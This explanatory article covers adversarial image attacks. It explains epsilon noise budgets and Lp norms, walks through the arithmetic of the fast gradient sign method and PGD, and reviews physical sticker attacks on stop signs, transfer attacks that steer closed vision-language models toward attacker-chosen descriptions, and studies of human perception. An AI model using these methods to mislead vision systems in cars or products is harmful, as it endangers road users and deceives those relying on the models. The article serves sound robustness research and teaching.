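# Noise budgets in adversarial image attacks, and how camera-captured images fall outside them unnoticed

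## What an adversarial image is and what an attacker may change

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered so that a computer model gives a wrong answer about it, while a person would still give the right one. In the usual example, a passer-by reads a road sign as STOP and the model identifies it as a speed limit. Research on such images grew quickly after 2013, and most of it holds the attacker to a noise budget, written ε (epsilon), which caps how much the altered image may differ from the original. The budget is a proxy for whether anybody would notice the change, which is harder to measure.

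### How pixel values become a label

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. Each is usually a whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the most the format allows). A stop sign cropped to 200 by 200 pixels is therefore a list of 120,000 numbers. An image classifier takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "stop", "yield" or "speed limit 45". A neural network does this mostly by multiplication and addition. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights set in training, sums the products and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score.

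Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a tiny change to an image's pixel values can change the label a network gives it. They started from a picture that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label of their choosing. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. One of their figures shows a column of altered pictures, all of which AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled "ostrich". The average change was less than one per cent of the range a pixel value can take.

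The amount of noise does not explain why adversarial images fool a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits, so heavy that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. It got none right when they instead used crafted changes roughly a sixteenth as strong.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to plain addition. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, and the weights have an average size of *m*. An attacker who may move each value by at most ε moves it up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every small move then pushes the score the same way, and the score shifts by

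$$\epsilon \times m \times n.$$

The cap on each value stays the same however large the picture is, but the shift in the score grows with the number of values. Suppose each of the stop sign's 120,000 numbers changes by one step out of 255, and the average weight is 0.001. If every step pushes the score in the same direction, the score moves by 120. If the direction of each step is random, the pushes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.35 (assuming weights of equal size).

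Close to any given picture, a deep network behaves enough like a single weighted sum for the attack to work. The gradient, which software can compute in one pass, gives the direction in which changing each pixel value increases the model's error, and the attacker steps each value that way. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a 2023 survey by Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, reports no consensus on whether this near-linearity is the whole cause and lists limited training data as another possible cause.

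### Two conditions, and a stand-in for one of them

An adversarial image meets two conditions. The model misclassifies it, which is easy to check by running the model, and a person either does not notice the change or notices it but would still give the image the same label. For example, a person would not notice if every pixel value in a photo of a stop sign moved by one step, but would notice a sticker on the sign and still recognize it as a stop sign.

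Researchers disagree about whether the definition should require that people not notice the change. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the change to be imperceptible, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject with pairs of pictures that look identical to the human eye. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues dropped the condition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and treat what people may notice as a separate question for each attacker. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match needs to get past a copyright filter, but he can crop the picture or re-film a television screen because his viewers will tolerate it. A person who wants to walk past security guards in disguise needs a face that looks real, though it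 need not resemble his own. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where the attacker strictly needed a change that nobody could detect, and did not find a compelling one.

Putting every altered image in front of human observers would be slow, so researchers adopted a number instead. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set it out, an altered image *x′* counts as a valid attack on an original *x* if the model gets it wrong and

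$$\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon,$$

where *D* is some measure of distance between the two lists of numbers. (For images it is usually a norm, and the most common version caps the change to any single value.) The assumption underneath is that a change this small cannot alter what the picture truly shows. Gilmer and colleagues describe the norms in this role as "proxies for perception".

There were good reasons to accept the proxy, since it gives attackers and defenders the same rule and lets others refute a claim of robustness. Carlini and colleagues defend it on those grounds, while calling this kind of threat model "highly limited". The sticker shows one of the limits. Where white paper covers red paint, the green and blue values rise by most of their range, far more than any budget small enough to keep a change invisible would allow. Yet a passer-by who sees the sticker thinks nothing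 of it.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, wants and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivial to refute.

An untargeted attack on an image of a stop sign succeeds if the model gives it any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit 45". The difference matters when reading results because, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, an untargeted success on a large set of labels may amount to mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

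Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model, and may or may not be able to submit pictures and read the answers, perhaps with a limit on the number of tries. Some authors add "grey-box", but its meaning varies. Guesmi and colleagues use it for attacks that carry over between models, while *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses it for an attacker who knows a model's structure but not its parameters. Defenders should generally assume the white-box case, on the security principle that methods rarely stay secret.

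Black-box attacks are possible because an image crafted against one model often fools another, which is called transfer. The attacker crafts the image on a surrogate, a model he has access to, and then tries it on the target. In an early test of transfer, Szegedy and colleagues trained small networks on two separate halves of a set of handwritten digits. Images that fooled a first-half network every time raised the error of a second-half network only to 5.9%, against about 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. Stronger transfer required a larger change. When they amplified the crafted changes by about 40%, the second network's error rose to 43%, while random noise of the new strength still had almost no effect.

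Transferred attacks still work on current systems, but unevenly. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) use open image encoders to craft adversarial images, then submit them to closed commercial models that accept pictures and text. When asked to describe one of these images, the models give descriptions related to a target picture that the attacker chose. Newer models are not always easier or harder to attack, though *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that small GPT-5 models resisted its transferred attacks better than their GPT-4.1 counterparts.

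Papers in this field mostly report an attack success rate, the share of tested images on which the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. This rate depends at least as much on the model as on the attack. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B succeeded more than 45% of the time at the larger budgets, while success rates on Phi-3.5-Vision stayed near 2% at every budget. The rate also depends on the threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing rates across threat models.

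### Editing a file and changing a scene

The noise budget is part of the definition of what an attacker may change. That definition also assumes that the attacker edits the pixels directly, which Carlini and colleagues note is a common assumption and often left implicit.

An attacker with file access opens the picture of the stop sign and changes each of its 120,000 numbers by the amount he has worked out, and the model receives exactly the changed numbers. An attacker with scene access never touches the file. He changes the physical setup, and the camera then produces the numbers. Wei and colleagues sort these physical attacks by where the change is made. The attacker can alter the object, for example by putting a sticker on the sign. He can alter what lies between the object and the camera, for example by shining light on the scene. Or he can interfere with the camera, as in *Adversarial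 camera stickers* (2019), where a dotted sticker on the camera changes the pictures without altering the object.

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to measure how photographing an image affects small, budgeted changes to it. They printed clean and adversarial pictures on office paper, photographed the pages by hand with a phone in ordinary indoor light, cropped out the pictures and ran the classifier on them. They used 102 pictures for each setting. With the one-step gradient method and ε = 16 (out of 255), the classifier got 36.3% of the altered files and 36.4% of their photographs right, so printing and photographing did not weaken the attack. It got 79.8% of the photographs of clean pictures right. A more refined method cut accuracy to 1.0% on files but only to 60.0% on photographs, probably because it relies on delicate combinations of exact pixel values that printing and photographing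 destroy.

In the same experiment, the success rate depended on which pictures the attacker printed. If the attacker prints only pictures that already fool the model confidently as files, accuracy on the photographs drops from 36.4% to 5.1%, with the same method, budget and camera. But the changes don't always survive printing and photographing. When *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with another phone, printing destroyed the ordinary digital changes and the model labelled the pictures correctly. Only attacks that took the printing and photographing into account succeeded, in many cases bringing accuracy to zero. How often an unadapted attack survives is therefore unsettled, but both experiments show that some changes within the budget can.

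In both, ε applies to the image file sent to the printer. The photograph of the print has new pixel values, which also depend on the paper, ink, room light and phone. ε does not limit the changes these introduce.

A small change to a real sign may be useless to an attacker because the camera may not register it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore aimed for a change that is "visible, but inconspicuous". They put black and white stickers shaped like graffiti on a stop sign, reasoning that people would see them but have no reason to suspect them, because graffiti on signs is common. In a white-box attack on a classifier they had built themselves, the stickers produced the label they wanted for every picture taken in the laboratory and for 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

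Commercial cars are harder to attack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks that hide a sign from a model on four car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had averaged 51.6%. Faulty reproduction is unlikely to explain the gap, since the rebuilt attacks matched or nearly matched the published rates under the original test conditions. One cause Wang and colleagues identified is that once the system detects a sign, it keeps the result until the car has passed, so a hiding attack has to work at every moment when a detection could be stored. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign at all ten only about 35% of the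 time. Storing detections helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because the attack only has to succeed once.

Gilmer and colleagues object to the whole scenario because anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. The objection is fair, and it means that going unnoticed is seldom strictly necessary. It still helps the attacker, as they grant, because an attack that nobody spots can run for longer and is easier to deny.

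The road sign can be an image file, a photograph or the physical sign on its post. In the file, ε is measured in steps of pixel value. The photograph's pixel values depend on the light and the camera as well as on the sign. A passer-by sees only the physical sign. If the noise budget is a proxy for whether a change goes unnoticed, does it still work as one when the pixels come from a camera?

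## What an epsilon noise budget measures

A noise budget compares two lists of numbers. Subtract the reference image *x* from the altered image *x′*, value by value, and the result is a list of changes, some up and some down. A norm turns this list into a single number for its overall size, and the budget caps that number:

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

The letter *p* identifies the norm. For a picture with *d* values, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, define it as

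$$\|x' - x\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |x'_i - x_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With *p* = 1 the formula adds up the sizes of all the changes, and with *p* = 2 it gives the straight-line distance. As *p* grows, the biggest change dominates more, and at *p* = ∞ only the biggest change counts. L0 counts the values that changed and does not follow the formula. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists L0, L2 and L∞ (L-infinity) as the three widely used norms.

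A greyscale image might have four pixels, with the values 100, 150, 250 and 50. One attacker changes every pixel by 4 levels, while another changes a single pixel by 8.

| | Pixel values | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moved by 4 | 104, 146, 254, 46 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| One pixel moved by 8 | 100, 150, 250, 58 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The two altered pictures are the same L2 distance from the reference. An L∞ budget of 4 allows the small changes everywhere but not the single larger one, while an L0 budget of 1 allows only the single larger one. "A budget of 8" is therefore ambiguous without a norm, though in image papers a number given alone usually refers to L∞.

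The norm ball is the set of all images within the budget. In L∞ it is a box, because each value can move within its own interval regardless of the others. In L2 the values share one allowance, so a large change to one leaves less for the rest.

The choice of norm depends on the task. Carlini and colleagues suggest L0 where each input is either on or off, because such an input can't change by a small amount. Results also don't carry over neatly from one norm to another. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still reports L0, L1, L2 and L∞ separately, and in its table for one standard image dataset, a different entry ranks first under each norm.

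### Eight, 8/255 and 0.031

The same L∞ budget can be written as a number of pixel levels, a fraction of 255 or a decimal. Much software divides the stored pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A change of 8 levels then becomes 8/255, or about 0.031, and a change of 16 levels becomes 16/255, or about 0.063.

A decimal value of ε can mislead if the pixel scale isn't given. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 in a well-known early example with a picture of a panda. They equate this value with the smallest step in an 8-bit image after their classifier has converted the pixels to its own scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, one step is 0.0039, so 0.007 would be nearly two steps.

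Each common test set has its customary budgets. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, 32 pixels square. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used 0.3 on MNIST, which is 76.5 levels, and 8 levels (8/255) on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 value remained in use, and *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes it as the most commonly reported task on RobustBench, a public ranking of models. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Kurakin and colleagues tried budgets from 2 to 128 levels and used 16 or less for their printing experiments.

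Recent attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use similar budgets. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows 16 levels by default and compares budgets of 4, 8 and 16. It also runs two competing attacks from 2026 at 16 levels.

The reasons for these values vary more than the values themselves. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a sensible classifier should ignore differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, because an 8-bit image discards them. That argument covers only changes smaller than that. For MNIST, they justified a much larger ε of 0.25 by noting that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits.

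Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 16 because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, instead recommends making ε as large as possible while the picture still belongs to its original class. The change may then be plainly visible, as it is on MNIST, where an ε of 0.3 is almost a third of the full range. A paper's ε may therefore depend on whether people would notice the change or on whether they could still recognize what the picture shows.

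On either reading, the budget has an upper limit. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. Some researchers think the usual budgets are already too high. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* calls 8/255 unrealistically strong on CIFAR-10, because even simple detection software catches nearly all the pictures that the benchmark's standard attack alters at that budget.

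### How an attack spends its budget

The fast gradient sign method is the one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and it spends the whole L∞ budget at once. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss *L*, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. He keeps only the sign of each entry, up or down, and moves every value by ε in that direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

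where *y* is the correct label. Discarding the size of each entry looks wasteful, but it follows from the norm. L∞ registers only the largest change, so once one value has moved by ε, the attacker can move all the others by ε without using any more of the budget.

One long step relies on the gradient staying the same all the way across the ball, and in a deep network it often doesn't. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many short steps of size α and recomputed the gradient after each one. Repeated steps could carry a value past its limit, so every step ends with clipping, which sets any value that has gone too far back to the nearest permitted one. For a reference value *X* and a proposed new value *X′*, the rule is

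$$\mathrm{Clip}(X') = \min\{255,\; X + \epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X - \epsilon,\; X'\}\}.$$

In this line, the terms with ε keep the value inside the budget, and 0 and 255 keep it inside the range a file can store.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues use it, runs the same loop from a random starting point inside the ball. "Projected" refers to the clipping, which moves any picture that has left the ball to the closest point inside it.

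Here are two steps on the four-pixel picture, with ε = 8 and α = 5. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, the attack starts at the reference and the gradient signs are made up.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100 | 150 | 250 | 50 |
| Permitted interval | 92–108 | 142–158 | 242–255 | 42–58 |
| Gradient sign at the reference | + | − | + | − |
| After step 1 | 105 | 145 | 255 | 45 |
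| Gradient sign at the new picture | + | + | + | − |
| After step 2, before clipping | 110 | 150 | 260 | 40 |
| After clipping | 108 | 150 | 255 | 42 |

Clipping does nothing in step 1, because every value is within its interval. In step 2, clipping stops pixels 1 and 4 at the limit of the budget and pixel 3 at the top of the range. Pixel 2 returns to its starting value because its gradient changed sign. The fast method would have changed the pixels to 108, 142, 255 and 42 in one step, leaving pixel 2 on the wrong side of its starting value.

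Real attacks take smaller steps and more of them. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack with seven steps of 2 levels each, which could change a pixel value by 14 levels if the budget didn't limit the change to 8. Kurakin and colleagues changed values by one level per step and chose the number of steps so that values could change by the full ε. At ε = 16, they used 20 steps.

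In L2, the budget limits all the changes combined, so projection scales them by the same factor. If the four pixels have each moved by 6 levels, the L2 distance is 12. To return to a budget of 8, the attacker multiplies every change by two thirds, which leaves each pixel 4 levels from the reference.

The budget limits where an attacker may search, but it doesn't measure how well he searches. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, then tested it against several attacks, all with ε = 8. It labelled 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, 56.1% after the fast method, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. A claim of "56% accuracy at ε = 8" would have been true for the weakest attack, but about ten points too high for twenty-step PGD.

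To test whether a better search was possible, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball for five pictures from each data set. The final losses for each picture clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence about those networks but not proof, as they acknowledge, because an isolated point with a higher loss could still exist somewhere in the ball.

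A larger budget doesn't always make a crude attack more effective. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the fast method on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, even the smallest budgets roughly halved the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy then stayed about level up to ε = 32 and fell almost to zero only as ε approached 128, where people could no longer recognize the pictures.

### How large a budget of 8 is

Many classifiers take colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. With three values per pixel, that makes 150,528 values. If an attacker moves every one of them by 8 levels, the L∞ distance is 8 and the L2 distance is

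$$8 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3{,}104 \text{ levels}.$$

Engineers often describe the same change by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the full range of a pixel value with the typical size of the change, on a logarithmic scale in decibels. A higher PSNR means the two pictures are closer. Here the typical change is 8, so the PSNR is 20 × log₁₀(255/8), or about 30 dB. The table gives the same calculation for other common budgets, again with every value moved by the full amount.

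| Picture | Number of values | ε in levels | L2 distance | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 76.5 | 2,142 | 10.5 dB |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 8 | 443 | 30.1 dB |
| 224 × 224 photograph | 150,528 | 8 | 3,104 | 30.1 dB |
| 224 × 224 photograph | 150,528 | 16 | 6,208 | 24.0 dB |

The two photographs with ε = 8 have the same PSNR, but the larger one has 49 times as many values. The shift in a model's score grows with the number of values unless the weights shrink to match, so the same ε can allow a larger shift on a full photograph than on a thumbnail.

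L2 distances are harder to picture because changes that look very different can have almost the same distance. Turning a black square of 7 by 7 pixels white changes 147 values by 255 each, which gives an L2 distance of about 3,092. Changing all 150,528 values in the photograph by 8 adds faint grain all over and gives a distance of about 3,104. An L2 budget of 3,104 allows both changes.

Changing all 784 pixel values of an MNIST image by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces an L2 distance of 8.4. Yet Mądry and colleagues, who also tried attacks limited in L2, noted that at a distance of only 4.5 the changes were large enough to confuse a person. An attacker with an L2 budget can concentrate the changes on a few strokes of the digit, whereas an L∞ budget of 0.3 prevents this by capping the change to each pixel.

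### What the number leaves out

A norm depends on the sizes of the changes and on nothing else about them. Suppose an attacker moves *s* values by *a* levels each. As Sen and colleagues work out, the distance is then

$$a \times s^{1/p}$$

for every *p* above zero, wherever in the picture those values are. Moving 288 values by 8 levels gives an L∞ distance of 8 and an L2 distance of about 136. The changes could be scattered dots, a solid block or a ring around an animal's eyes, and each norm would come out the same. People, by contrast, noticed changes around a cat's eyes sooner than scattered ones when Sen and colleagues tested them.

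The norms also don't measure the pattern of the changes. Shuffling the changes across the image leaves every norm the same, whether the result looks like film grain or spells a word.

An epsilon budget also ignores the content of the picture, because subtracting *x* from *x′* cancels whatever the two images share. A change of 8 levels measures the same on a clear sky as on gravel, although it is easier to see on the sky. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects that the norm treats all pixels alike, even though those on an object's edges tell a viewer far more than the others. He argues that erasing an important edge can move an image only a small distance, and that two pictures from different classes can lie very close together.

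ε is calculated only from the two image files, so viewing conditions don't affect it. It stays the same whether someone views the altered picture on a phone in sunlight or enlarged on a monitor in a dark room, for a second or a minute, with or without the reference beside it.

Changes that no one would call an attack can easily exceed the budget. Brightening a photograph evenly by 9 levels produces an L∞ distance of 9, which exceeds a budget of 8. The L2 distance is 3,492, which is also larger than for any image in the L∞ ball. Most photographs brightened this way would look like slightly longer exposures.

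Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel produces a much larger distance. Along a row that crosses the edge of a dark post against a bright wall, the values might be 40, 40, 40, 220, 220. After the shift they are 40, 40, 220, 220, 220, so the value at the edge has changed by 180, more than 22 times the budget. If that edge runs the full height of a 224-pixel colour photograph, the L2 distance from this one column is about 4,670. Borji points out that a slight shift or rotation is almost invisible to people but can produce a large distance in any of these norms.

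Two hand-held photographs of the same stop sign, taken a second apart, rarely line up to the pixel, so the second usually lies outside the norm ball of the first even though nobody has touched the sign. The budget also has to be measured from a reference image, and Gilmer and colleagues ask where that image comes from and whether the attacker gets to choose it. An attacker who edits a file starts from an existing image, which serves as the reference.

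### Why researchers keep using it

Researchers use pixel norms partly out of habit. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used them. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception. The rest gave no justification.

There are better reasons than habit. A norm is cheap: one subtraction per value and a maximum or a sum. It also suits the way attacks work. L2 has a gradient nearly everywhere, so an attacker can make the distance itself part of what he minimizes, and the L∞ limit needs only the clipping rule. (L0 is more awkward, since a count jumps from one whole number to the next and gives a gradient nothing to follow.)

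A stated budget makes results comparable. *RobustBench* (2020) runs a standard collection of attacks, AutoAttack, against the models it ranks, and gives access to more than 80 of them. Ranking them this way would be impossible if each paper defined a small change differently. A stated budget also determines what would refute a claim about a defence. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a defence is claimed to withstand any attack with an L2 distance up to 1.5. Fooling it with a larger change reveals something useful about the model but doesn't refute the claim.

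The budget also allows proof. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) uses the standard definition: a model is ε-locally robust at *x* if it gives the same label to every picture within ε of *x*. For a model that is a single weighted sum, anyone can check this by hand. Let the weights on the four-pixel picture be 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4, and let a score above zero mean "stop". The reference scores

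$$0.5 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 150 + 0.1 \times 250 - 0.4 \times 50 = 25.$$

An attacker can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 1.2ε. At ε = 20 the maximum reduction is 24, so every picture in the ball still scores above zero, including untested ones. At ε = 21 the maximum reduction is 25.2, and the attack succeeds.

It is much harder to determine whether any change within the budget alters a deep network's answer. With ε = 8, each pixel value has up to 17 permitted settings, and the number of different images in the ball around a 224 × 224 photograph has about 185,000 digits. That is far too many to check one at a time, though certification methods can cover the whole ball at once for some networks. No such method can prove that nobody would notice a change, because that claim has no definition in terms of pixels.

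The noise budget does not describe real attackers, and the people who popularized it mostly said so. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* leaves constructing a good distance measure to future work. Mądry and colleagues chose the L∞ ball to capture "perceptual similarity" and called for fuller notions of it. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow calls the norm-ball problem a "toy game" and compares it to drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He recommends the problem for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but says it is not a model of real-world security.

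Carlini and colleagues present robustness to bounded noise as a minimal test. Passing does not show that a model would withstand a more realistic attacker, but they write that failing "almost certainly" means it would not. Borji, however, thinks the bound has kept researchers working on the wrong kinds of model, and would rather require that a model cope with visible noise, rotation, blur and shadow as well. The two positions are partly compatible, since a model that cannot handle a change of 8 levels is unlikely to meet Borji's requirements either.

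The minimal-test argument is strongest when the realistic attacker can also edit files, because he then has every option the budget allows and more. An attacker who works through a camera cannot set each pixel value as he likes, and printing can destroy a change that he did not design to survive it. A model's failure on the edited file is therefore a reason to worry about an attacker who designs his changes for the camera, but it does not reliably predict what happens if he simply prints the file.

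## What people notice, and why it is a separate test

Whether a change goes unnoticed depends on who is looking, what they can compare the picture with, and what they expect to see. When researchers call an attack invisible or stealthy, they may be making any of five claims, each about a different observer.

| Claim | Observer | What the observer does |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the altered image from its reference | Someone who has both images | Compares them side by side, or switches between them |
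| The altered image looks normal on its own | Someone who has only the altered image | Judges whether it looks edited |
| The change is visible but arouses no suspicion | Someone who comes across the image or object in ordinary life | Sees the change and thinks nothing of it |
| The scene looks normal, although the recorded image is visibly altered | Someone at the scene | Looks at the scene, not at the recording |
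| The correct label is unchanged | Someone asked what the image shows | Names the object |

If nobody can tell two images apart with both on the screen, the altered one also looks as normal as its reference when seen alone, and people will give it the same label. The reverse doesn't hold. A viewer might accept a slightly grainy photograph of a stop sign as normal until he switches between it and the original, and noise that everyone can see may still leave the word STOP easy to read.

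Any comparison with a clean sign would reveal the graffiti-like stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, but passers-by are used to graffiti. Viewers may likewise excuse flaws they expect in a photograph, such as moiré bands in a picture of a screen.

A person at the scene and a person viewing the photograph can see different things. If a lamp flickers too fast for the eye, someone standing beside the sign notices nothing, but the photograph may have dark bands across it. Anyone who opens the photograph will see the bands, but a car can act on its camera's pictures without showing them to the driver.

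### How much change people can see

A noise budget is usually meant to guarantee that nobody could tell the altered image from its reference. Sen and colleagues restated that assumption as a testable hypothesis. For some value of *p*, every picture has a threshold distance below which a typical viewer sees no difference, and at or above which the viewer sees one. Psychologists call this threshold the just-noticeable difference. If the hypothesis is true, every just-noticeable change to a picture moves it the same distance, whatever the change looks like.

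They recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square. The right arrow key made a change to the picture one step stronger, and the left arrow key made it one step weaker. Participants submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. They had to compare it with the original from memory, but could step back to the original at any time.

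Each photograph appeared with ten kinds of change, which made 30 trials. In four other trials, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20, to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention. Sen and colleagues dropped everyone who submitted before step 18 or after step 22 in any of those four trials, which left 42 people.

Eight of the ten changes moved a chosen set of colour values by the same number of levels, raising dark values and lowering bright ones. Two of these changed a single red value, one at the centre and the other at a random place. Three changed 288 values, one in scattered red dots, one in scattered dots of all three colours, and one in red around the animal's eyes. The other three filled a box of 8 by 12 pixels, a box of 101 by 101 pixels, and the whole picture. The last two changes used noise from real attacks, the fast gradient sign method and PGD.

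The table shows some of the median thresholds. Because every affected value moves by the same amount, each threshold is also an L∞ distance.

| Picture | Change | Values changed | Median threshold in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Small box, all colours | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | Large box, all colours | 30,603 | 12 |
| Cat | Scattered dots, red only | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Eyes, red only | 288 | 37 |
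| Panda | Scattered dots, red only | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | Scattered dots, all colours | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | Large box, all colours | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |

The two boxes on the cat are evidence against L∞ as a measure of what people notice. If people judged by the largest change to any value, they would have noticed both boxes at the same level, but the median was 35 for the small box and 12 for the large one. No single L∞ budget works for both. A budget of 20 allows large boxes that most participants had noticed at 12, and rules out small boxes at 30 that most of them had not noticed.

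Another norm could still explain the boxes. The distance for *s* values moved by *a* levels is *a* × *s*^(1/*p*), so a finite *p* gives the larger box credit for its extra values. The two distances are equal when

$$35 \times 288^{1/p} = 12 \times 30{,}603^{1/p},$$

which happens at a *p* of about 4.4. Someone who wanted to defend pixel norms could say that L∞ was merely the wrong choice.

The dots and the eyes on the cat rule out that defence. Both changes affect 288 values, so their distances at the threshold are

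$$62 \times 288^{1/p} \quad \text{and} \quad 37 \times 288^{1/p}.$$

The factor 288^(1/*p*) is the same in both. Whatever *p* is, the scattered dots are about 1.7 times as far from the original as the changed eyes when people first notice them, and no choice of norm can make the two equal. If position really made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about once in 100,000 experiments. (L0 fails too. It equals 288 at every strength, so it can't explain why people miss a faint change and see a strong one.)

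Two more results of this kind came from the panda picture. Participants noticed changes to all three colours of 96 pixels much sooner than changes to the red of 288 pixels, although both affect 288 values. They also noticed the large box at 6 levels but the whole-picture change only at 9.5. The whole-picture change was no easier to see, even though it is larger in every norm because it affects more values and moves each of them further. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the box stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

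Attack noise was easier to see than an even change of the same size across the whole picture. On the macaw, participants noticed PGD noise at a median L2 distance of about 1,049 and the even change at about 4,402. These distances correspond to typical changes of about 2 and 8.5 levels per value. On the panda, they noticed the fast method's noise at an average of about 4 levels per value, which for this method is also an L∞ distance of about 4, half the common budget of 8.

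People also missed changes far outside any usual budget. Many participants gave up without seeing a difference when a single red value moved by 128 levels, the most the experiment allowed. That change is 16 times an L∞ budget of 8.

Sen and colleagues then looked for a better measure among earth mover's distance (which compares the overall distribution of pixel values), structural similarity (which compares local brightness, contrast and structure), and distances inside a neural network. None gave the same value for all just-noticeable changes. The norm with *p* = 3 came closest, but its values still varied considerably. They didn't test distances learned from human judgements, which some defences use as budgets.

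The experiment used only three photographs, and participants viewed them on their own screens. They also knew the picture would change and could return to the original, which makes faint changes easier to find. Their thresholds are probably lower than those of someone who sees only the altered picture. This doesn't weaken the case against the norms, because the same people under the same conditions had different thresholds for changes that are equal under the norms.

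### Why one budget produces different detection rates

Other researchers have asked people to spot altered images without the original next to them. Their results for the same budget differ widely.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people recruited online through Prolific. Each person judged whether each of 50 bird pictures had been perturbed. They almost always missed the faintest changes, at 1/255. They identified most of the altered pictures from 4/255 upwards, and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that images at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks.

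Zhao and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about M-Attack-V2, their attack on vision-language models. They showed participants 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and asked them to label each one. Participants identified 27.4% of the altered images at a budget of 8 and 42% at 16.

Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at a budget of 16, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from M-Attack-V2 and 30% from its predecessor, M-Attack.

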